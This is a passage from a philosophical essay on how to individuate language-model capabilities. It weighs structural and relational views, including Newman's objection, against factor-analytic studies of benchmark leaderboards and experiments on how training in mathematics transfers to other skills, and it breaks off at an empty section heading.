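Azzano also tries a stricter rule, under which an explanation that names another power is incomplete until that power is explained too. Suppose three powers form a loop, each one a power to bring about the next. Explaining which power is the first then requires explaining which is the second, which requires explaining which is the third, which requires explaining which is the first. Under this rule, Lowe is right that powers can't be identified one by one through what they bring about. Bird's method still works, because it requires only that some other powers exist and are arranged in a certain way, without naming them.

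This is a good reply to the charge of circularity, and it works for capabilities as well as for powers. But it depends on every possible structure being asymmetric, which the broken link already makes doubtful. Azzano also acknowledges that he has to rule out two different structures with the same pattern, because a description of a power's place in one would also fit a power in the other.

Azzano rules out pairs of different properties that have exactly the same place in two matching structures, arguing that the difference between them would have no effect. We know physical properties only through their effects, so no experiment could reveal which was which, and he sees no good reason to believe in such pairs.

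His argument doesn't carry over to AI models. Two models' capabilities could both have the six-link pattern, with capability 1 being addition in one model and translation from German in the other. On the strict view, these are the same capability because they have the same place in the pattern. Yet the difference matters, and anyone could discover it by asking both models for a sum. This is possible only because people can look beyond the relations among capabilities.

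Tugby's other way to exclude matching structures of powers doesn't help here either. He argues that the actual world contains only one connected structure of powers, and that the same structure exists in every possible world because powers are necessary, timeless entities. This may work for physics, but developers have trained many language models, each with its own network of capabilities.

### Newman's objection

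So far the links have stood for a particular relation, sharing machinery. A theorist who wanted a purely structural description would also leave out what the links stand for, and claim only that the model has six capabilities connected by some relation with this pattern. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman explained why such a claim has almost no content. He was responding to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that science can discover only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions.

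Newman's argument takes three steps.

1. Take any six things, such as six teaspoons.
2. Number them from 1 to 6 in any order.
3. Define a relation that holds between two teaspoons exactly when the pattern links their numbers.

The teaspoons are now related in exactly the right pattern. The relation is odd, but logicians usually treat any list of pairs as a relation, and nothing in a purely structural description excludes this one. From the description, we therefore learn only that there are six things.

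The same trick works within a single model. There are 720 ways to number six capabilities. Because the pattern is asymmetric, each numbering produces a different list of linked pairs, and all the lists fit the description equally well. Addition is in place 1 in some lists and in place 4 in others. Asymmetry guarantees each capability a unique place only after someone has specified the relation, so it does not answer Newman's objection.

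Naming the relation makes the claim testable. Suppose a link from A to B means that training on A improves B. To test for a link, researchers would train a copy of the model on A and compare its performance at B before and after. Six capabilities make 30 ordered pairs to check, and the results depend on the model, not on how the capabilities are numbered. If the results have the asymmetric pattern, only one of the 720 possible numberings is correct. Naming the relation also rules out the teaspoons, because they can't be trained.

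Another advantage of this relation is that it can be one-way. Even without the link between 1 and 2, if training on 3 improves 4 but training on 4 does not improve 3, then 3 and 4 can't trade places, and neither can 2 and 5.

Lewis's definitions avoid Newman's objection in the same way, because they use phrases that people already understand, such as "is a component of". The definitions still work only if exactly one set of capabilities fits them. A theorist could leave the relations unnamed and require only that they be real causal relations rather than arbitrary lists of pairs. This would exclude most of the invented relations, but calling a relation causal says more than a description of structure can.

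"Training on A" seems to mean training on A's task, since one trains a model on addition by giving it sums. A strict theorist could rephrase the relation as "whatever strengthens A also strengthens B", which mentions only capabilities. The strict view allows named relations, so in this form it survives Newman's objection. But the rephrased relation could have the same pattern in the model where capability 1 is addition and the model where it is translation, so naming the relation doesn't tell those two capabilities apart.

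### Linking the network to inputs and outputs

The obvious remedy is to include relations between capabilities and things that are not capabilities. Two defenders of powers have proposed something similar. Yates, in *Inverse Functionalism and the Individuation of Powers*, keeps Bird's idea that each basic physical property is what it is because of its place in a structure, but he adds properties that aren't powers to the structure. One is being spherical, which a mathematical formula can define without mentioning anything spheres do.

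Yates compares this with functionalism, which identifies mental states by their causal roles, as Lewis did with pain. Pain is connected to other mental states, but also to tissue damage and wincing, which aren't mental. As Yates understands Lowe's principle, things of one kind can help identify each other as long as something outside that kind also helps.

Taylor (2021), in *A new solution to the regress of pure powers*, argues that powers owe their identities only partly to other powers, because their manifestations also involve objects. When a fragile vase smashes, the smashing involves the vase, which is an object, not a property. So even if every property is a pure power, a power's manifestation contains something more than powers. He says Lowe's objection therefore threatens only the claim that powers owe their identities entirely to other powers.

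Taylor's point applies even more clearly to capabilities. When a model adds 23 and 34, the result is the text "57", which isn't a capability. Nobody could say that "57" is a bundle of the model's capabilities, whereas an opponent of Taylor could restart the regress by saying that the vase is nothing but a bundle of powers. The regress is a problem for capabilities only if a theorist leaves out inputs and outputs.

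Suppose the network includes the fact that capability 2 contributes directly to correct sums. In the symmetric version of the example, without the link between 1 and 2, this single anchor gives every capability a unique place, because the only non-trivial automorphism moves 2 to the place of 5, and 5 doesn't contribute to sums. Anchoring capability 6 would not have helped, because that automorphism leaves 6 in place.

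Anchors also help distinguish the capabilities of the two models whose patterns match. If capability 1 leads from "23 + 34" to "57" in one model and from German sentences to English ones in the other, the anchored view counts these as different capabilities. Anchoring a capability gives it something like the nature that Busse found missing. He accepts that we could perhaps begin to explain how powers get their natures if some properties that weren't powers were already available. Input and output texts can fill that role for capabilities.

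The anchored view still needs a named relation as well as connections to the outside. If researchers anchor 2 to sums and 5 to translations but leave the relation among the capabilities unspecified, Newman's trick still works on the other four capabilities, which can be matched to the remaining numbers in 24 ways.

It is unclear how many capabilities need anchors. If each capability had its own task, the relations among them would not be needed to identify them, and the view would amount to defining capabilities by task. The relations matter most for capabilities that have no test of their own. In the small theory built on Lewis's method, working memory was a component of both reasoning and arithmetic, and only those two were linked to scores. But the less distinctive such a capability's role is, the less reliably the relations identify it. In another model, something quite different might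 be the shared component of reasoning and arithmetic, and on the anchored view it would count as working memory unless the theory included more about working memory.

Taylor would say that a defender of pure powers can accept outside help without giving anything up, because the view claims that dispositions exhaust the nature of every property, and dispositions may involve objects as well as powers. A relational theorist can say the same about capabilities, since a connection to sums is still a relation. But the strict view allows only relations to other capabilities, so a theorist who accepts even one anchor outside them has abandoned it.

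A strict theorist might replace each anchor with another capability, connecting addition to recognising digits and writing numerals instead of to the texts themselves. This would add two nodes and could remove a symmetry. But recognising digits would then have to be identified by its own place in the network, and recognising German words could occupy the same place in another model.

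## Do benchmark scores reveal one network of capabilities?

An anchored network is of little use unless researchers can find out what is in it. One source of evidence is public leaderboards, which record how thousands of models scored on the same tests. A statistical method called factor analysis reduces these scores to a few latent factors, which many researchers treat as the models' capabilities. But in general, infinitely many sets of factors are compatible with the same scores, so the scores can't identify capabilities in this way.

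### The factor model

Factor analysis assumes that every score is a weighted sum of a few factors plus an error:

x = Λf + ε

For one model, x is the list of its test scores and f is the list of its levels on the factors. Λ is a table of weights, called loadings, that measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. The errors, ε, cover whatever is specific to a single test, such as an unusual answer format. Analysts usually rescale the scores and factors so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the models.

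Suppose three tests, in algebra, arithmetic and translation, measure two uncorrelated factors. Algebra has loadings of 0.8 and 0 on the two factors, arithmetic has 0.7 and 0, and translation has 0 and 0.8. The first factor would naturally be called mathematics and the second language. To predict the correlation between two tests, one multiplies their loadings on each factor and adds the results. For algebra and arithmetic this gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0 × 0 = 0.56. Translation has a predicted correlation of 0 with both.

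We can plot each test as a point on a graph, using its two loadings as coordinates. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees and leave the points where they are, every test gets new loadings on two new factors, A and B.

| Test | Mathematics | Language | Factor A | Factor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Arithmetic | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Translation | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

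The predicted correlations are the same as before. For algebra and arithmetic, 0.57 × 0.49 + 0.57 × 0.49 is still 0.56, and for algebra and translation the two products still add up to 0. But the factors now look like different capabilities. Factor A improves all three scores, so an analyst might call it general ability. Factor B improves translation and worsens mathematics, so it looks like a leaning towards language. If a model is good at mathematics and average at language on the first description, then on the second it has above-average general ability and leans away from language.

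This works at any angle and with any number of tests. If R is a rotation and Rᵀ is the rotation that undoes it, then

(ΛR)(Rᵀf) = Λf

so the rotated loadings and rotated factors predict exactly the same score for every model. Adding more tests, which was Freiesleben's remedy for networks that fit too many things, doesn't remove this freedom.

Rotation also affects the relations between capabilities, and the strict view identifies capabilities only by these relations. Mathematics and language are uncorrelated in the example, but analysts may also choose factors that correlate. Mathematics and factor A have a correlation of 0.71, and with suitable loadings they reproduce the scores just as well. So the scores don't determine whether the model's two capabilities are related.

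Rotation can also change a factor's importance. Before the rotation, the mathematics factor accounts for 64% of the variance that the two factors explain, and afterwards each factor accounts for 50%.

### How analysts choose a rotation

Analysts have to add an assumption to get a single answer, most commonly that each test depends heavily on only a few factors. They then choose the rotation with many loadings close to zero. Varimax, a standard automatic procedure, does roughly this, and in the example it would favour mathematics and language. The assumption is questionable for language models, since Zhou and colleagues found very few questions that involved only one kind of demand.

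Principal component analysis, a closely related method, instead defines its first component as the weighted total of scores on which the models differ most, and each later component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. This tends to produce one broad component followed by contrasts between types of test. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers use a theory to decide in advance which loadings are zero. This can fix the rotation, but the result is only as reliable as the theory behind those zeros.

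Sometimes the fitting procedure builds in the assumption. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that penalises large loadings, which pushes many of them towards zero. Without the penalty, rotated versions of the paper's basic model would fit the data equally well. The penalty is a sensible way to get a readable result, but it doesn't come from the AI models' answers.

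A study that finds a single factor avoids the rotation problem, because the analyst can only reverse the factor's direction. But it finds only one capability, so it has no network in which reasoning could be distinguished from translation.

### One general factor or several

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, recounts two early studies. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, although their factor model fitted the scores poorly by the usual standards. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models. They first tried to use broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the theory of human cognitive abilities that Freiesleben starts from, but could not get an acceptable fit. They settled on one general factor, which accounted for about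 66% of the variation in scores, and a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing.

More recent studies also find a strong general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, report a single general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. They then gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology, covering abstract reasoning, spatial working memory and adjusting to rule changes. Results on these tests correlated positively with standard benchmarks, but Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that the tests also measure distinct abilities. If so, the single factor partly reflects the choice of benchmarks, but ten models are too few to establish this firmly.

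Krumdick and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks. Their dataset, WILD, contains the answers of 65 models from 26 organisations to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. The main analysis excludes models designed to reason at length before answering. One factor explained almost 70% of the variation. To decide how many factors to keep, the researchers used parallel analysis, which compares the data with random data of the same size. Up to three factors were larger than chance would produce.

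Researchers used a three-factor model to predict how unseen language models would do on 112 tasks. Using each language model's answers to only 16 well-chosen questions, they predicted its scores with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. This is good evidence that scores have a simple structure, but it doesn't support any particular list of capabilities, because rotating the factors would not change the predictions. The number of factors is also uncertain, since two factors, or more than three, sometimes predicted better.

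### A general factor that may be weakening

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asks whether the general factor has changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had results on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first principal component explained 90% of the variation in those 19 models' scores.

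For the comparison over time, he dropped the science benchmark and divided the models by release date:

| Period | Models | Share explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers moved from larger versions of the same design to models that reason at length or use tools. That is plausible, but these groups are tiny. The last figure depends on four models, too few for the parallel analysis he used elsewhere, and none of the analyses he could check confirmed a second factor. He describes most of his results as provisional.

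Part of the general factor arises because newer models score higher on all five benchmarks. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All the correlations remained positive, so release date doesn't explain the whole pattern.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores and found that seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of a trade-off, in which models get better at one capability by getting worse at another. But the subtraction would produce negative correlations even without a trade-off. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, so once it is removed, each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their correlations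 must average about −1/4, which is almost exactly what he found. The negative average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, though the individual correlations could still be informative.

### Six structures for one leaderboard

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares rival structures directly. It uses answers from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models run by the company Hugging Face. The leaderboard's six benchmarks include MMLU-Pro, IFEval (which tests whether models follow precise instructions) and BIG-Bench Hard (a varied set of difficult puzzles). The researchers repeatedly sampled questions and fitted six structures to the samples.

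The fit error in the table measures how badly a structure reproduces the correlations between questions. By convention, values up to about 0.06 are very good. The prediction score is the same kind of score that Zhou and colleagues reported for their demand ratings, and it covers only answers left out of the fitting. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Structure | Fit error | Prediction score |
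|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor only | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Benchmark factors that correlate with one another | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues prefer the fifth structure, a bifactor model, because it best balances fit, prediction, simplicity and ease of interpretation. The most flexible structure fits slightly better but predicts poorly, which suggests that it overfits the data.

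Choosing the bifactor model is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how the capabilities are related. The third structure has the same fit error and predicts almost as well. In that structure, a model's specific capabilities on different benchmarks are related because they all depend on general ability, whereas in the bifactor model they are unrelated to general ability and to each other. The first structure, which has no connections, also predicts as well as the bifactor model, and only its poor fit counts against it.

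The bifactor model also has more factors than there are benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues point out that two AI models could therefore get the same scores on all six benchmarks and still differ in their capabilities, for instance if one made up for lower general ability with skills specific to each benchmark.

The researchers also tested the benchmark factors by shuffling the questions so that each supposed benchmark contained a random mixture. Flexible structures could still fit well, so a good fit doesn't show that a benchmark's questions belong together. None of the six structures fully accounted for the connections between questions from different benchmarks.

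### Could the general factor be model size?

Large models tend to do better than small ones at almost everything. This alone could make scores on different benchmarks correlate, just as older children read better and run faster than younger ones. Someone who tested pupils without recording their ages might find a factor common to reading and running and mistake it for a capability.

Kearns argues that researchers have made this mistake with language models. A model's size, measured in parameters, is a design choice and not a capability. Standard factor analysis leaves size out, so if size affects most scores, the method can only represent its effect as a factor. He notes that Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

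He analysed 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as working out dates, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average correlation between scores on pairs of tasks was 0.64. When he removed the effect of model size from every score, the average fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains some, but not most, of the tendency for scores to rise together.

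In a five-factor analysis that used no information about model size, one factor accounted for 72% of what the five factors explained and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. A curve based on model size predicted 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for scale.

That seems too strong, since about half of the differences on the factor are unrelated to the number of parameters. Some of that half may still come from scale in a broader sense, because models of the same size can be trained with different amounts of data and computing power. But it could also come from differences in capability.

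### Separating size from capability

Kearns's alternative, which he calls the structured capabilities model, keeps the equation x = Λf + ε but adds another for the factors:

f = w log(n) + u

Here n is the model's number of parameters, w gives the effect of size on each capability, and u is the part of each capability that size doesn't explain. Size influences every capability, but it no longer has to appear as one itself. Two models of the same size can still have different capabilities, and each test can still have its own errors.

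He makes one other change. Scores can't rise above 100%, and even a model that guesses will get some multiple-choice questions right, so he assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability increases. In practice, he replaces each score B with

log((B − c) / (1 − B))

where c is the score expected from guessing, and then rescales the result for each task.

This model has three substantial factors, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of what the factors explain. Kearns describes the first as most important for simple counting and interpreting formulas, the second for tasks such as recognising sarcasm and judging causes, and the third for following a situation through several steps. All three still increase with size, but they start to rise at different sizes.

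His results suggest that changing the scale of the scores, rather than including size, made the dominant factor disappear. When he used the S-shaped curve without including size, he found nearly the same three factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. He says that including size exposed the dominant factor as an illusion, but a factor's share can also depend on the rotation, as the algebra example showed, so a fall from 72% to 41% isn't enough to show that a factor was unreal.

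The comparison of fit is mixed as well. These are the results with the S-shaped curve:

| Measure | Better when | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | Higher | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA | Lower | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| SRMR | Lower | 0.0110 | 0.0135 |
| AIC | Lower | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC | Lower | 222,703 | 219,439 |

The first three measure how closely a model reproduces the pattern in the data, and all three are slightly worse with size included. This is probably because the structured model must also reproduce the relation between size and each of the 19 tasks using only the five capabilities. AIC and BIC measure how probable the model makes the data, with a penalty for complexity, and both are better with size included. Kearns gives these more weight because he is looking for the simplest adequate explanation. That is defensible, but a researcher who cared most about reproducing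 the correlations would choose the model without size.

His second experiment tested how well his model predicts scores. He left out one task at a time and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task to learn how those scores depended on the capabilities, and predicted the top 20%. He compared his model's predictions with those of a method that uses principal components as capabilities, and with predictions from size alone.

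The structured model had an average squared error of 1.156, compared with 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone. It beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference between the two averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task about the order of events. The advantage of both methods over size alone is more striking, and evidently means that scores on other tasks contain information about a model beyond what its size provides.

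Kearns therefore makes a good case that analysts should account for model size, but a weaker one that the general factor is just size. Hardy and colleagues use the same leaderboard, keep the general factor, and estimate how size affects it. They find that it rises strongly and consistently with size, while several benchmark-specific factors hardly change.

### Different samples give different networks

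The same confounding is a problem for anyone who identifies capabilities by their correlations. Suppose that, across models of many sizes, size accounts for half the variance in both algebra and translation scores, and the rest of the variance in each score is unrelated to the other test. The two scores then have a correlation of 0.5 across all these models but 0 among models of equal size. An analyst would find a link between the two capabilities in the first group but not in the second, even if some models belonged to both.

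The results also depend on the choice of tests. Hardy and colleagues treated BIG-Bench Hard as one benchmark among six and found that, apart from the general factor, little in it varied with the models' size or with how developers had trained them. Kearns analysed its tasks separately and found three substantial capabilities. Both analyses may be correct, but they differ on how many capabilities these tasks involve.

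In Krakauer's analysis of five benchmarks, programming contributed about as much to the general factor as anything else, with a weight of 0.45. When he added MMLU-Pro, programming's weight fell to 0.20, though the set of models also changed because only nine had scores on all six benchmarks. In the five-benchmark analysis, adding one model, DeepSeek V3, turned the direction of the general factor by 6.4 degrees.

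The release of DeepSeek V3 did not change what GPT-4 could do. But if correlations across models determined a capability's identity, GPT-4's capabilities could become different ones whenever another company released a model. This is hard to believe, which supports the earlier reply that correlations are only evidence about capabilities.

A relational theorist could answer that the relevant correlations are across all possible models, and that leaderboards provide only a sample. But those correlations would depend on how common each kind of model is among the possible ones, and nothing about the models determines that. Real leaderboards are also not a neutral sample. Hardy and colleagues note that many entries on theirs are modified or merged versions of a few original models, so its 4,000 entries provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would. The leaderboard also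 stopped accepting submissions in March 2025, so it contains none of the models released since.

### Capabilities that always rise together

Suppose each model's mathematical ability equals its scientific ability. A test with loadings of 0.5 on mathematics and 0.3 on science then gives the same scores as a test with those loadings swapped, or one with a loading of 0.8 on mathematics alone, because only the total loading affects the scores. Factor analysis would therefore find one factor where there were two capabilities, and testing more models like these would not separate them.

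Kearns's data include a similar case, in which scores on two tasks have a correlation of 0.93. One task has questions about a table of penguins, and the other has questions about a row of coloured objects. A single capability used in both tasks would produce this correlation, but so would two capabilities that improved together. It is natural to prefer the first explanation because both tasks involve looking up facts in a list. That reason is based on what the tasks require, and a theorist who defines capabilities by task could give it too.

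Capabilities that have the same correlations in one group of models can have different ones in later models. This is a problem for a strict theorist, who might say that capabilities with all the same correlations are one capability, just as Tugby says that powers with the same relations are one power. Among the seven models that Krakauer analysed from March 2023 to March 2024, the scores for competition mathematics and advanced science had a correlation of 0.92 once he removed the general factor. Among seven models from the following six months, the correlation was 0.13. With so few models, chance may have affected these figures a lot. But if the change is real, it is more natural to say that mathematics and science were different capabilities all along than that one capability became two in the summer of 2024.

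### What interventions could add

A relational theorist's best reply is that capabilities also have causal relations, which researchers can test by intervening, for instance by training a model on algebra. If algebra and translation rise together only because both improve with model size, this training might improve algebra but not translation. The test uses a single model, so the result doesn't depend on which other models are on a leaderboard. Kearns says his analysis can't establish causes, and suggests intervening on the circuits linked to capabilities as a next step.

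Hardy and colleagues' data hint at what such experiments might find. Models that used a chat template, a format associated with training to follow instructions, scored higher on the factor specific to IFEval and lower on the one specific to MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories. Such a difference could help separate two capabilities that both improve with model size. But this wasn't an experiment, and the developers who used chat templates may also have done other things differently.

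Interventions would make some rotations much more attractive than others. In the three-test example, suppose training on algebra raises the algebra score by 0.8 and the arithmetic score by 0.7 but leaves the translation score unchanged. These changes exactly match the loadings for mathematics, so the simplest explanation is that the training improved only mathematics. If other kinds of training also tended to change either mathematics or language alone, that would be a strong reason to prefer this pair of factors.

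The rotated factors could still explain the result if the training increased general ability and also made the model lean away from language, just enough to keep its translation score the same. This explanation predicts the same scores, though it sounds contrived. To reject it, we have to assume that training on algebra usually changes one capability at a time, which would be false if improving one capability tended to change its neighbours.

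## Does a capability stay the same when its neighbours change?

Training a model on algebra can reveal how its capabilities are related, but it can also change those relations. If a capability is defined by its relations, the algebra capability researchers test afterwards may not be the one they set out to train. Philosophers of language have debated a similar problem for decades, because some of them think a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words.

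### The objection from holism

According to meaning holism, the meaning of "elephant" depends on everything a speaker believes about elephants. Someone who learns that Seattle's zoo has four of them would then mean something new by the word, and words that partly get their meanings from "elephant" would change too. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked the view in 1992 for making meaning unstable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), if the view were true, nobody could change their mind about a claim, because the sentence they now reject would no longer mean what it meant when they accepted it. Two people would also share a meaning only if they agreed about everything.

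A parallel argument applies to the strict relational view of capabilities:

1. A capability is the one it is because of all its relations to the model's other capabilities, and nothing else.
2. A model's capabilities form a single connected network.
3. Any two models differ in at least one of these relations, and so does almost any model before and after further training.
4. Therefore, no two models share a capability, and further training replaces every capability a model has.

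A complete description of a capability's place in the network includes the rest of the network, so one change alters the description of every capability. In the network of six capabilities, capability 6 was linked to 3 and 4 and was three steps away from capability 1. Cutting the link between 1 and 2 leaves 6 with the same two links, but no capability is now three steps away from it. The complete description of its place has changed, so on the strict view it has become a different capability.

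This conclusion would undermine ordinary claims about progress. A developer who says that a new version of a model is better at arithmetic assumes that arithmetic is the same capability in both versions. A researcher who says that large models are usually better at arithmetic than small ones makes the same assumption.

A relational theorist will probably want to deny that every change in a capability's relations changes the capability. Relations might determine a capability the way votes determine the winner of an election, where one more vote rarely changes the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that holism about meaning requires a further assumption, that any change in what determines a meaning also changes the meaning. But a theorist who rejects this assumption has to explain which changes matter. Fodor and Lepore doubted that anyone could do this for words, and preferred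 the view that each word has its meaning independently of the others.

Their alternative resembles defining capabilities by task and has a similar weakness. It works better for "cat" than for "unless", much as a task definition works better for addition than for reasoning.

### Two models that are equally good at arithmetic

Two hypothetical models, P and Q, both answer 90% of a set of arithmetic questions correctly. Their developers then train both models further on the same arithmetic problems. P gets better at programming and Q doesn't.

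On the strict relational view, P and Q never had the same capability, because practising arithmetic improves programming in only one of them. The view also implies that it was a mistake to call them equally good at arithmetic. The anchored view leads to the same conclusions if it counts every relation, because adding test scores to the network doesn't remove the difference.

On the task-based view, both models can do arithmetic equally well. Why the practice helped only one of them to program is a separate question.

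A mechanist would want to examine how each model adds. If both models use the same procedure, they share the capability, and perhaps only P uses that procedure when it programs. If Q has memorised its sums, they don't share it.

The strict verdict is the hardest to accept, because Q may already have been so good at programming that practice at arithmetic didn't improve it further. The strict view would then imply that Q has a different capability for arithmetic because it is the better programmer.

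### Training on mathematics and testing everything else

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran an experiment close to this one. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at each problem and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

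| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

The two models moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics. Some of the changes were tiny, but the difference in direction on CodeContests is probably real. The researchers also measured success on that test over 1,024 attempts per problem, and Qwen's rate rose from 19.7% to 25.8% while Gemma's fell from 23.3% to 21.2%.

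Qwen and Gemma don't match P and Q exactly. Gemma started out better at mathematics and gained only two points on MATH500, so it may have learned less from the training. That could explain why its programming didn't improve, but not why it got worse at CodeContests.

Researchers can draw such results as a skill graph, with an arrow from one capability to another if training on the first improves the second. Qwen's graph would have arrows in both directions between mathematics and programming. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to its training, without adding training steps, Qwen scored 46.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 33.1% after training on mathematics alone. Gemma's graph would need a different kind of arrow, because training on mathematics made it worse at CodeContests, a programming test. But on DELTA, another programming test, Gemma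 improved and Qwen did not. Where the arrows go therefore depends on which tasks count as programming.

The relations between capabilities also depend on how researchers train the model. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, one with reinforcement learning and the other with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, here written by a larger model. The two models scored about the same on some mathematics tests. The reinforcement learning model scored 87.8% on MATH500 and 38.0% on AIME 2025, and the fine-tuned model scored 85.0% and 37.0%. But on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% with reinforcement learning and fell to 21.9% with fine-tuning.

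So whether training on mathematics improves this model's programming depends on the training method. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) distinguishes five common ways to train a model on mathematics, and each could produce a different graph. A strict theorist who wants to use these arrows has to specify the method, and a method such as "imitating worked solutions to mathematics problems" is hard to describe without mentioning a task.

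### How far to trust the arrows

Huan and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B-Base a score of 10.7% on ACPBench, whereas Cheng and colleagues gave the same model 54.3%, presumably because they ran the test differently. The starting score affects Huan and colleagues' transfer index, which divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain on mathematics. Their reinforcement-learning model scores 79.6 on this index for other kinds of reasoning. Most of that comes from ACPBench, where the score rose to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%. If the starting score had been 54.3%, the same final score would have been a relative gain of about 20%.

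After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen's score for following instructions changed in opposite directions in two studies. It rose slightly in Huan and colleagues' study, from 69.2% to 70.0%, and fell in Cheng and colleagues', from 66.2% to 59.6%. Both teams used problems from the same source, but their training runs were not identical.

A score can also fall without the capability being lost. After supervised fine-tuning, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model fell from 42.2% to 0% on a test called Science but rose from 42.4% to 56.1% on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of difficult science questions. It is very unlikely that the model lost all its scientific knowledge. More likely, its answers were no longer in a form the Science test could score, or they were cut off, since that test allowed much shorter responses than GPQA-Diamond.

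Developers who try to remove a capability (unlearning) have to watch for the same mistake. They also want to know about side effects, such as whether removing knowledge of dangerous chemistry has made the model worse at ordinary chemistry. On the strict view, this question makes no sense, because removing one capability would already have replaced the other with a different one.

Huan and colleagues looked for damage inside the model by comparing its internal states on the same questions before and after training. They measured how far the average state moved along the two main directions of variation, and suggest that such a measure can distinguish erased knowledge from weight changes that leave knowledge intact. On mathematics questions, the average shift was 8.5 with reinforcement learning and 19.2 with fine-tuning, which fits their view that reinforcement learning disturbs a model less.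 But on tests that need little reasoning, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 70.0% on following instructions and the fine-tuned model scored 42.3%. A mechanist therefore can't infer the loss of a capability directly from the size of the shift.

### Why the same training can have opposite effects

Cheng and colleagues propose an explanation based on strategies, such as searching through every case or repeatedly halving a sorted list. In their theory, training on mathematics makes a model favour certain strategies, and this preference carries over to similar problems in other subjects. The model keeps its original preferences among the strategies that remain. In the idealised case where a suitable strategy always leads to the right answer, the chance of success after training is

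p(S and M) / p(S)

Here S is the set of strategies that the training favours, M is the set that works on the new problem, and p gives the model's probability of choosing them before the training.

Suppose four strategies are available for a programming problem, and models P and Q choose them with these probabilities:

| Strategy | Favoured by the training | Works on the problem | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
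| A | Yes | Yes | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | Yes | No | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C | No | Yes | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| D | No | No | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Before the training, both models succeed half the time, using A or C. The training leaves them with only A and B. P's chance of success rises to 0.4/0.5, or 80%, while Q's falls to 0.1/0.5, or 20%.

Cheng and colleagues found some evidence that training narrows the range of strategies a model uses. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before reinforcement learning and 16 more after it, then used another language model to classify the strategies. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy that did not appear in the 16 earlier answers to the same question. These strategies may have been rare before training, as the theory requires, or new.

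If this explanation is even roughly right, it weakens the strict view. P and Q tend to use different strategies for programming, and one can describe those strategies without mentioning any other capability. Nothing in the example suggests that the models differ in arithmetic.

### Counting only core relations

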